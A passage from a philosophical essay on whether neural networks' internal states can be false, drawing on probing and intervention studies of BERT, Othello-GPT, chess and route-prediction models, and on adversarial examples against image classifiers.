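The third criterion only requires that misrepresentation be possible. Harding also defines what it is for a particular activation to misrepresent, and this is the part that bears on actual errors. The researcher takes an input that the network got wrong and applies an intervention, a, which replaces h(s) with a slightly different activation, a(h(s)). The intervention has to bring the probe's reading closer to the truth:

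> D(p(s) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(p(s) ‖ g(h(s))).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution, q, matches another, p:

> D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z) / q(z)],

where the sum runs over the labels z. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. When p gives all the probability to one label, it reduces to −log₂ of the probability that q gives to that label.

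The intervention must also leave everything else nearly as it was. For any other property Y, with its own probe g_Y,

> D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0.

An intervention that does both is a correction. On Harding's definition, h(s) misrepresents the property if and only if a correction improves the output in the expected way.

The probe g is only a stand-in for whatever the later layers use to extract information from h(s). Nobody knows how they do this, and there is no reason to think that they contain anything like g. So the definition requires the two conditions to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do. This excludes probes that are more complicated than necessary, and perhaps all nonlinear ones. In practice, a researcher would train several probes and hope that they are typical. She also can't check every other property, so she would check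 the ones that might offer a rival explanation of the mistake, and keep the change to h(s) small.

Finding a correction is fairly easy. The researcher works out which small change to h(s) would reduce the probe's error on the true label, makes that change, and repeats. This is gradient descent again, but it adjusts the activation, not the weights. Harding suggests adding a penalty for steps that change the outputs of probes for other properties.

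### "John danced waltzes across the room"

Harding's own example concerns BERT, a 2018 language model, after further training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the intervention, the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 and "verb" 0.9. The word is a noun, so the divergence from the truth is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The researcher adjusts the activation until the probe gives "noun" 0.9, which reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. A second probe, for the tense of "danced", gives "past" 0.95 before the intervention and 0.94 after, and the divergence between these two outputs is about 0.001 bits. The intervention therefore counts as a correction, at least by these two probes.

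Suppose BERT gave the sentence a 0.3 probability of being grammatical. If the correction raises this to 0.8, the researcher's explanation gains support. If the probability rises only to 0.31, the explanation fails for this activation. BERT may have used some other activation to classify the word "waltzes", or it may have given the sentence a low probability for a different reason, perhaps because people more often dance *a* waltz.

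A rise to 0.8 could still mislead, because the intervention might simply push BERT towards accepting things. The same technique can move an activation towards any label, true or false, and this allows a further check. In "John waltzes across the room" the word is a verb. If the researcher pushes the activation for that sentence towards "noun", BERT ought to start rejecting it, because a sentence in which "waltzes" is a noun has no verb. The probabilities of "grammatical" might then look like this:

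| | "John danced waltzes across the room" | "John waltzes across the room" |
|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| After pushing towards "noun", if BERT uses the state as a sign of the part of speech | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the same push, if BERT makes no use of the state here | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| After the same push, if it merely favours the answer "grammatical" | 0.80 | 0.96 |

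Only the results in the second row support the claim that the original state was false about "waltzes".

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already run an experiment of roughly this kind in *Under the Hood*. They used a small language model of an older design, which reads a sentence one word at a time. It sometimes failed to make a verb agree with its subject when several words separated them. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. Just after the model had read the subject, they adjusted its activations so that the probes' predictions moved slightly towards the correct answer. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the adjustment it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability.

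Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, but there were only 41 of these, so the gain was three sentences. On 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences. The nudge made little difference to how well the model predicted text in general, which is some evidence that it did not change other properties, though much less than Harding's second condition requires.

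The experiment is fairly good evidence that the activations the probes read affect the verb, but weaker evidence that those activations had been false. The label that the researchers supplied, singular or plural, was in effect the right answer, so they may only have given the model a hint. The waltz example is better designed in this respect, because BERT would still have to get from "noun" to "grammatical". So is an experiment in which researchers alter one square in a network's representation of a board and look at the moves it then makes, because the network would still have to get from the altered board to a move. In defence of Giulianelli and colleagues, they intervened several words before the verb, and the effect on the model's states lasted through the words in between and grew in some parts of the model.

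### A false state and a missing one

Activations that carry no information about parts of speech do not misrepresent anything about "waltzes". Harding distinguishes this case from misrepresentation, in which the activations generally do carry the information, but the later layers treat one of them as if its input had a label it lacks.

Her definition does not quite preserve the distinction. In a variant of the invented example, the probe at first gives "noun" and "verb" 0.5 each, a divergence of 1 bit from the truth. Raising "noun" to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits, and BERT might well accept the sentence as a result. Both conditions would then hold and the output would have improved, so the definition, strictly applied, implies that the original activation misrepresented "waltzes". It seems more natural to say that the activation did not represent the word as either a noun or a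 verb until the researcher changed it. Similarly, filling in a blank part of a map would help a lost man just as much as correcting a wrong street, but the blank part did not give him false information.

To fix this problem, we should count a state as false only if the probe's reading before the correction was fairly certain and wrong. Harding's measure of information captures this certainty. On her measure, a single activation carries more information relative to a probe the more certain the probe's reading is, whether or not the reading is right. An even split of probability between two labels has an uncertainty (entropy) of 1 bit, the maximum, while a split of 0.1 and 0.9 has 0.47 bits.

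The results in *Under the Hood* suggest that when the model chooses the wrong verb, its internal state sometimes lacks the subject's number and sometimes has it wrong. Probes on one component of the model's second layer were right about 90% of the time on average when the model chose the right verb, and about 62% when it chose the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so on average the information in the failed sentences looks more weak than wrong. But some of these sentences contained a noun of the other number between the subject and the verb, like "estimates" in a sentence about an average. After the model had read that noun, the probes' accuracy fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the activations no longer contained the information, but that doesn't seem right, because a probe without that information should still be right about half the time. If it is right much less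 often than that, it must be reading the wrong number in most of the sentences, as it would if the second noun's number had replaced the subject's. A slight shortfall could be chance, but a large one would be the experiment's best evidence that some states were false rather than just empty.

### A good map read badly

Harding includes misrepresentation as the third criterion for representing so that it can explain failure. Yetman objects with his two maps of Toronto, the accurate one that a traveller holds upside down and the one that is right only about the highways. He concludes that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so the criteria need not include misrepresentation.

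The correction test works well for the traveller, at least at first. His map is already accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and the fault must lie in how he uses it. Baker and colleagues call this kind of error "misuse". Their example is the person in prism glasses, because something goes wrong between the information in her visual system and her reach.

Networks can fail in the same way. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He tested six models with 4 to 12 billion weights, each before and after the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. In every model, probes could tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly, even from the activations at the point where the answer forms. Yet several of the models answered badly before the later training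 and accurately after it. To find which activations carried the improvement, Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into the other. By the middle layers, the activations at the words after the statement carried it. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he examined this way. So the models that answered badly did so because they did not use information that a simple probe could read from their activations, not because they represented the truth of the statements wrongly.

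The traveller who always holds maps upside down is still a problem for this test. Harding says that a representation is incorrect if it leads the later layers astray when they interact with it "in the usual way", and the traveller's usual way is to hold the map upside down. If somebody redraws his map with south at the top, he will hold it so that it matches the city, and he will reach his destination. Judged by the way he reads maps, the original was wrong and the redrawn one is right.

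Laubrock found something similar when the same models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often rated the human texts as more likely than the AI texts to come from an AI. The activations are mostly right when read with the probe, but seem to be mostly wrong when read in the way that produces the answers. If the probe is supposed to stand in for the later layers, then the accurate probe is the wrong one to use here. A defender of the functional account could say that the correct reading is the one training established. That may be the best answer, but it relies on the network's history rather than the test.

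The driver on the highways raises a different problem. Correcting the streets on his map would not improve his driving, so by Harding's definition the map does not misrepresent them, even though it shows them in the wrong places. Harding can reply that her criteria are relative to a task. When he drives on highways, he doesn't use the streets on the map, so for that task the map doesn't represent them. It represents the highways correctly, which is why he succeeds. If he takes a job delivering parcels, he will use the streets, the map will misrepresent them, and correcting it will help.

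Yetman anticipates this reply and thinks it gives up too much explanatory power. Having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any other two points in the city. A claim that holds only for one task explains much less. He does not think this is a serious fault in Harding's work, given her practical aims, but he would keep tasks out of a general account of representation.

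Yetman is right that misrepresentation can harm performance, but the "if and only if" in the definition is too strong. A map that shows the streets incorrectly is wrong even before a driver uses it to deliver parcels. Similarly, a false internal state may not harm performance on the task a researcher chooses, so an intervention that leaves performance unchanged is poor evidence that the state was true. The researcher should test the intervention on tasks that depend on the property the state represents.

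### Labels from outside

Suppose the experiment works as well as it could. When the researcher corrects the activation, BERT accepts "John danced waltzes across the room". When she shifts the activation for "John waltzes across the room" in the wrong direction, BERT rejects that sentence. Would Hutto and Myin have to admit that a state of BERT had been false?

Critics could point out that the researcher supplied every standard in the experiment. Linguists decided that "waltzes" is a noun in the first sentence, and the test uses their decision as p(s). The researcher also chose the task, which determines whether a change in the output counts as an improvement. If the task were instead to reject all sentences about dancing, BERT's initial rejection would be correct and the same change to the same activation would make the output worse, even though nothing about the network would be different.

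Harding would not deny this. She stipulates the task to avoid deciding whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Baker and colleagues make the related point that studies of what information a system could use can't settle which description of its task is right. For example, whether the texture of a maze's walls is useful information to a rat depends on whether its task is to solve the maze or to find food, since a rat that wants food might climb out.

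An enactivist could then redescribe the experiment much as she would the classifier's mistake about the cow. She could say that the word "waltzes" put BERT into the state that verbs usually produce, and that the researcher moved it into the state that usually goes with nouns.

Defenders of functions can answer that training set a standard before the experiment. BERT learned to judge grammar from labelled sentences, so there is a fact about which judgments its training favoured. That deals with the perverse colleague. But nobody in the example trained BERT on parts of speech, so a standard for the activation has to come from how similar activations helped BERT judge grammar. Radical enactivists reject the claim that such help creates a correctness condition. The experiment can show that the activations help in this way, but not that this help makes them true or false.

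The correction would work just as well on a network that had BERT's weights by accident, so its success does not favour the functional account over rivals that ignore a network's history.

If the labels are the problem, one might try to do without them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the third criterion in a way that seems to allow this. The researcher transfers the relevant information from the activation for an input that has the property to the activation for another input. The criterion is met if the network then becomes predictably more likely to mistake the second input for one with the property. They summarize this as "representations can be causally intervened on".

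This version has some merit, because the misrepresentation requirement is only that error be possible, and producing an error on purpose is a good way to show that it is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding co-wrote, does much the same with a simple circuit that compares two faces. When both faces are smiling and the researcher sets the variable for "same expression" to "different", the circuit gives the wrong answer.

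But if the criterion requires only that somebody can intervene, it no longer tests for content. Turning the dial of a thermostat predictably changes the temperature of a house, and adding 5 to the signal in a pair of self-adjusting headlights predictably dims them. Every part that affects what a machine does would pass, so the third criterion would add nothing to the second. To say that the network has made a *mistake* about its input, we have to know what the input is like, so the test still needs labels. Harding also argues against correcting a mistake with an activation borrowed from another input, because the borrowed activation is an improvement only if the network got that other input right. If BERT has a general difficulty with dances, its activation for "John danced polkas across the room" may have the same fault.

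Even with the labels in place, somebody has to choose which algorithm the network is supposed to carry out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that treats two different inputs as the same. The network has a false state only if the right standard is the simple algorithm that it almost carries out. It perfectly follows a longer algorithm that includes the exception, and by that standard none of its states is ever false. This is another form of the disjunction problem, with the exception in place of the cow at night.

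The paper's main reason for preferring the simple algorithm is that it may predict more. If we suppose that a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking each pair for sameness, we will expect her to manage with arrows too. A list of exceptions would give us no reason to expect anything. The paper also discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that almost any network carries out any algorithm that fits its behaviour, if researchers may translate between the activations and the algorithm's steps however they like. That is a good reason to distrust a correction found with a very complicated probe.

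### Results that would favour each side

The appeal to prediction suggests how an experiment could provide evidence for or against content even if we haven't settled where standards come from. If "the state was false about whether 'waltzes' is a noun" explains more than "the network failed", we should be able to use it to predict results that the researcher did not build into the correction.

Suppose a network that judges grammar, translates into French and answers questions makes mistakes about "John danced waltzes across the room" in all three tasks. It rejects the sentence, translates "waltzes" with the verb *valse* instead of the noun *valses*, and has no answer to "What did John dance?" The researcher finds a correction using only the probe and the grammar judgments, then leaves the corrected activation in place and tries the other two tasks. If the translation and the answer also come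 right, that is strong evidence that the original state was false. The claim that the network represented "waltzes" as a verb predicts all three repairs, while the claim that it merely failed predicts none of them. An enactivist could say that one state coordinates several responses that go with nouns, but she would have to explain why these responses belong together. The obvious reason is that each of them is right only if the word is a noun.

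The change that repairs the judgment of grammar might instead leave the translation as it was, or garble it, so that each task needs its own correction. Or the researcher might be able to predict the effects of changing the activation from the answer it makes more likely, and knowing the part of speech might not improve her predictions. The activation would then look more like an instruction to reject the sentence than a report about a word, so "it failed" would be the better description and the enactivist would be right about that state. Networks contain many states, and there is no reason to expect the test to give the same result for all of them.

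An enactivist could still reply to the three repairs that the state had only failed to match the word, and that matching is not the same as being true. But her "match" would have to hold exactly when the word was a noun, so she would expect the same results from every further correction as someone who called the state false. Their only remaining disagreement seems to be whether such a condition counts as a correctness condition, given that people first wrote down which words are nouns.

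## Wrong board positions and incoherent maps inside sequence models

In a board game such as Othello, the rules and the moves so far determine the colour of every disc, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, as it does when linguists decide whether "waltzes" is a noun. If a network given only the list of moves has internal states that track the discs, anyone can check those states against the board. Researchers have also changed such states and looked at which moves the network then made. The results are the best evidence so far that a state inside a network can be wrong about something specific, although in most of these experiments the researchers created the wrong state themselves.

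### Writing a different board into Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or which squares are next to each other. The next move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

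The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got more than 20% of squares wrong, but slightly more complex probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. These more complex probes got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, without changing the list of moves. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because unedited activations still carried the original position forward. In one of their examples, the next layer changed the disc back after the first edit.

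Suppose the player to move has a disc on B6, the opponent has discs on C6 and C7, and no other discs matter. D6 is a legal move because it traps C6 against B6. C8 is illegal because the line from C8 through C7 and C6 ends at an empty square. If C6 were the player's own colour, D6 would be illegal and C8 would be legal, since it would trap C7. So if the researchers change only the model's state for C6, a successful edit should make the model stop predicting D6 and start predicting C8.

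For each of 1,000 positions, the researchers compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases they wrote in boards that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

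No game produces the unreachable boards, so it is harder for an enactivist to say, as she could about BERT, that the researchers merely put the network into a state that other inputs usually produce. She would have to say, square by square, that each part of the state usually goes with a particular disc, and that the later layers combine the parts as the rules of Othello require. That is still a causal description, but it is close to what people mean when they say that the network represents a board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses Othello-GPT as a case study in arguing that activations have truth conditions.

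In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work after all if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. These probes were right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer. The researchers could then edit a square by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such a probe with the best guess that ignores every change of colour, and finds that the probe recovers 92% of what that guess misses.

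Linear probes that classify squares as black or white from Othello-GPT's activations are correct on only 75% of squares. Anyone relying on these probes would have concluded that the model was wrong about a quarter of the board, when the errors came from the choice of labels.

### Deleting a chess piece

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) did a similar experiment with a chess model trained on 16 million games between human players. About 99.8% of its moves were legal, and linear probes read 99.6% of squares correctly. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before the edit, the share was low mostly because the model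 kept moving the piece that was supposed to be missing.

A false state in which the square is empty fits the results better than an instruction not to move that piece, because it also explains why the share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. So at least 6.6% of the moves after the edit were legal only if the piece was gone, as when a queen moves onto the square where a pawn still stands. An instruction to leave the pawn alone would not explain the queen's move.

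In Karvonen's example, the edit that deleted one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Some of the remaining illegal moves may therefore come from damage to the model's representation of the rest of the board.

### Errors that nobody induced

The edits to Othello-GPT and the chess model show that both models rely on their internal boards and indicate what the edited parts represent, because a false board would lead to particular illegal moves. The edits don't explain the illegal moves that both models make when their boards haven't been edited, which may have quite different causes.

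The closest study of unaided errors is Balogh and Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They trained 24 chess models and had a program play White against them. The program never touched the activations and made only legal moves, but it chose moves likely to lead the model into an illegal reply. Its strongest version succeeded in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games, even though some of these models made legal moves more than 99.8% of the time in ordinary test games. In many of the successes, the model wrongly declared the game over rather than misplacing a piece.

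Another version of the program chose whichever legal move made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the false board decoded by the probe caused an illegal move, that move should usually be legal on that board. For the six models trained only to predict the next token, this was true of 14% to 39% of the illegal moves, so most were illegal on the decoded board too. (A sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board plays no causal part in choosing the move.

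That conclusion seems too strong. Their probes read only the last layer, but in Karvonen's models and in Othello-GPT the board is easiest to read somewhat earlier. By the last layer, a network may retain little more than it needs to output a move. The probes for these six models also identified only 60% to 92% of pieces correctly. If the illegal moves include wrongly declared endings, the figures also understate how often a false board fits an actual chess error. It is still quite possible that a sizeable minority of the illegal moves came from a false board.

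In other studies, as in Laubrock's, a model that gives a wrong answer often also contains the right information, so it would be misleading to say that it simply has a false internal state. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 74% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models that follow a variable through a computer program, where the value the probe recovers is often the model's second choice. For arithmetic, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds that probes can recover both the model's answer and the correct one, which helps to predict the model's mistakes.

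A model can also reach a false state by correctly updating from an earlier mistake. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tests models that write out a long series of swaps and track the order of the items. Their final answers were often wrong, but mostly because they had written down a wrong swap and then applied it correctly. When the researchers supplied the right swaps, the models tracked the order for hundreds of steps.

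The clearest unaided case may come from robotics. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) studies models that choose a robot's actions and also predict what will happen next. In one example, the model predicts that an open door is closed, and the robot takes the wrong action and gets stuck. The false prediction would explain the failure, but the example is only an illustration and doesn't show that the robot would have got through with a correct prediction.

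### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have taken an illegal move that a model made on its own, corrected the matching mistake in the decoded board, and checked whether the model then made a legal move. Othello-GPT would be a good subject because its probes are highly accurate. In the tests reported in *How High Is 0.6?*, its preferred move was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, so a million positions should produce nearly 600 errors.

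For each error, a researcher would decode the board from a middle layer and check whether the illegal move would be legal on that board. She would then correct the relevant squares and let the model finish. For comparison, she would make an equally large change to a wrong square that was irrelevant to the move.

| What she finds | What it suggests about the illegal move |
|---|---|
| A matching mistake in the board, and correcting it repairs the move | A false board explains it |
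| A mistake in the board, but correcting it changes nothing | The board may be false, but the error came from elsewhere |
| A correct board | The fault lies in how later layers used the board, or in a route that bypassed it |

The result in the first row would be more convincing if the model's other preferred moves had also fitted the decoded board better than the real one. That would also help address the worry that the probe misread the model's board. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which searches for situations in which models of simple physical scenes fail, points out that a probe that reads ordinary states well may misread the unusual ones the search finds, so the measured error can't be blamed on the model alone. Positions where a model makes an illegal move are unusual in the same way. But if the probe had merely misread a correct board, "correcting" the board should not repair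 the move.

Results of the third kind are likely late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves before the layer where it gets the whole board right. Sometimes its moves are legal even though no layer has the whole board right. It may use shortcuts when few empty squares are left, although editing its internal board still changes its moves at that stage. It also makes the most mistakes in these positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

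Errors made just after a player has had to pass are more promising to study. An Othello player with no legal move misses a turn, but the model's input lists only the squares played and doesn't record the pass. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move is legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. Perhaps the model sometimes fails to register the pass. Every disc on its internal board would then belong to the wrong player, and its illegal moves would tend to be ones that were legal for the opponent. Cao and colleagues have trained probes that distinguish such moves from other illegal ones, but they used illegal moves substituted into games and left causal tests to future work. If swapping "mine" and "yours" throughout the activations corrected the moves after a pass, a single false representation of whose turn it was would explain these errors.

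Suppose the experiment succeeds. Othello-GPT plays C8 illegally, the decoded board has the wrong colour on C6, and correcting C6 brings back D6. On the functional account, the state for C6 was false. Hutto and Myin could say that it was only in the wrong condition, and both accounts predict the repair. But the enactivist can specify which wrong condition leads to C8 only by mentioning what the state should have matched, the disc on C6, as with the red square in the memory test. "The state was wrong about C6" is shorter and omits nothing that helps predict the moves.

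### Streets that depend on the route taken

Saying what a network has wrong is much harder when its mistakes contradict one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions between places in Manhattan. The trips came from records of taxi rides, and the directions followed either the shortest routes, approximately shortest routes, or random walks through the streets. Each model received a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as north or east, and learned to predict the next turn. Almost every turn the models predicted was possible. In the model trained on random walks, a probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time.

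The researchers then drew the street map implied by routes that this model generated. It had streets running in impossible directions and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

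The drawing program looks for streets that fit whatever routes it receives, so it would produce a map whether or not the model contained one. Its output therefore doesn't show that the model had a false map of Manhattan. A more informative test compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. On any map, true or false, the same streets lead away from an intersection however one got there. In about half of the cases, the model trained on random walks allowed some series of turns after one route but not after the other. The models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes did so in at least 90% of cases.

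The inconsistency of the shortest-route models is a little hard to interpret. Their training data contained few roundabout routes, so a low probability for a turn might mean that drivers don't go that way, not that there is no street. This explanation is much weaker for the model trained on random walks.

If a model allows a turn east after one route to an intersection and rules it out after another, it contains no single claim about the street that could be false. So it seems better to say that the model has no map than that it has a false one. Parts of the model may still be false. A drawer of cards with directions on them is not a map, but a card that reads "turn east at the bank" is wrong if no street runs east from there. An enactivist would compare the cards to habits, which can send a driver the wrong way without being false, and that comparison seems quite natural for these models.

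The model's state for the current intersection is a better candidate for a state that can be false, since it is usually right but might be wrong on a particular ride. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in a hundred with another possible turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The model may have lost track of its location, or it may have had the right location but no suitable directions from there. Their comparison of outputs can't show which happened, but editing the state for the intersection might.

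They also applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The model trained on random games did well, but the model trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same position as if they led to different ones. The model trained on random games therefore has the stronger claim to an internal representation of the board that could be false. It is also the model in which researchers have edited that representation most successfully.

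*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) goes further and treats invalid moves in a game as confirmation that a language model isn't consulting any maintained state. But a player with a wrong picture of the board would make invalid moves too. Inconsistency would count against a maintained state, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that gpt-4o made the same mistakes when they rephrased or translated a question, but often not when they asked a very different question that depended on the same information. This looks more like a set of separately stored answers than a single map. However, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday problem can make both people and language models more or less accurate, even when the two versions seem to call for the same understanding of the situation.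 Since people do have false beliefs, such unevenness can't show that a system has none.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force depend on the two masses and the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and ignored distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered the correct law every time.

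The model seems to have had no law of gravity, since a false law should have produced the same wrong formula each time. It had learned to predict positions, which doesn't require a law. Kepler used ellipses to predict the positions of the planets long before Newton, and we wouldn't say he had the formula for gravity wrong. The formulas also describe what the model did after further training on forces, so they are poor evidence that it had a false state before that training.

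The same paper reports an Othello result that is harder to classify. The researchers took networks that could already predict legal moves and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one exactly. Further tests suggested that the networks tend to treat different boards alike when those boards allow the same next moves.

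If an internal state of such a network stands for one exact arrangement of discs, it is false whenever a disc is wrong. But if it stands for "some board on which these moves are legal", it can be true even with a disc wrong, as long as the legal moves are right. The edits to Othello-GPT don't settle this disjunction problem, because their success was measured by changes in the legal moves. The broader content fits the training, which rewarded the network only for predicting moves. But a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal now may do so later in the game, which gives some support to the narrower content.

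## Adversarial images and the question of what a classifier gets wrong

A classifier that labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" has given the wrong label. Whether any state inside it is false depends on what that state is about, which might be gibbons or some pattern of pixels that photographs of gibbons usually contain. Mistaking a cow for a horse at night raises the same difficulty, but nobody chose what the cow would have in common with a horse. With adversarial examples, researchers decide exactly which pixels to change, so they can investigate what those pixels have to do with gibbons.

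### From "panda" to "gibbon"

The panda comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. The calculation behind gradient descent can also show how a small change to each pixel, instead of each weight, would affect a network's error, and this is enough to make an adversarial image:

> x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. L is the network's error, which depends on its weights θ, the image x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the error rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far each value moves. The weights stay the same, while every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount in whichever direction makes "panda" less likely.

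People cannot see the difference between the original and altered panda images, but the network labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. The formula only pushes the image away from "panda" and does not select the new label. To aim at a chosen label t, an attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the change instead of adding it, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

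An example with invented numbers shows why such small changes add up. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, and raising any one of them by one step changes the score for "gibbon" by 0.001, up for some and down for others. If every value moves one step in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score usually changes by less than 1. If every value moves one step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150. Goodfellow and his colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation, which happens because networks respond nearly linearly to small changes.

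This explains how the attack works, but not whether the altered pixels have anything to do with gibbons.

### Mislabelled pictures that teach the right labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a clever way to investigate this.

1. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including horses, frogs and ships.
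2. They gave each training photograph a wrong label. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, so that every frog became a "horse" and every horse a "ship".
3. They altered each photograph slightly, until the classifier gave it the wrong label they had chosen.
4. They trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. To a person, this collection looks completely mislabelled.
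5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection. The new networks gave the correct label to these shares of the ordinary photographs:

| What the network trained on | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
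| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising. Every picture labelled "horse" in that version looked like a frog, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary frogs "horse" and get almost everything wrong. Yet the new network often recognised ordinary horses. It must have learned this from the altered pixels, which suggests that they share something with ordinary photographs of horses.

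Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns useful but non-robust features. For them a feature is any quantity f(x) that one can compute from an image. Let y be +1 for pictures of horses and −1 for the rest. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

> E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging small alteration δ to each picture:

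> E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A horse's outline is probably robust in this sense, because changing each pixel slightly leaves the outline in place. A non-robust feature is also a real predictor of the label in ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can make it predict the wrong label.

This also helps to explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with the fixed-rule labels. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by alterations made for the original classifier. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Training rewards whatever predicts the label, and does not favor ears or a tail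 over a pattern that people cannot see.

Later work has extended the finding beyond deliberate attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such patterns in medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that they also mislead networks about unaltered photographs. A classifier's everyday mistakes may therefore have the same source as some of its adversarial ones.

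### Alterations that teach nothing

One possible flaw in the experiment is that altering a picture towards "horse" might make it look very slightly like a horse. Gabriel Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a new network can learn a little from such traces when the wrong labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues replied by pointing to the fixed-rule version, where relying on what is visible in each picture would lead the network to the wrong answer. That seems to deal with the problem.

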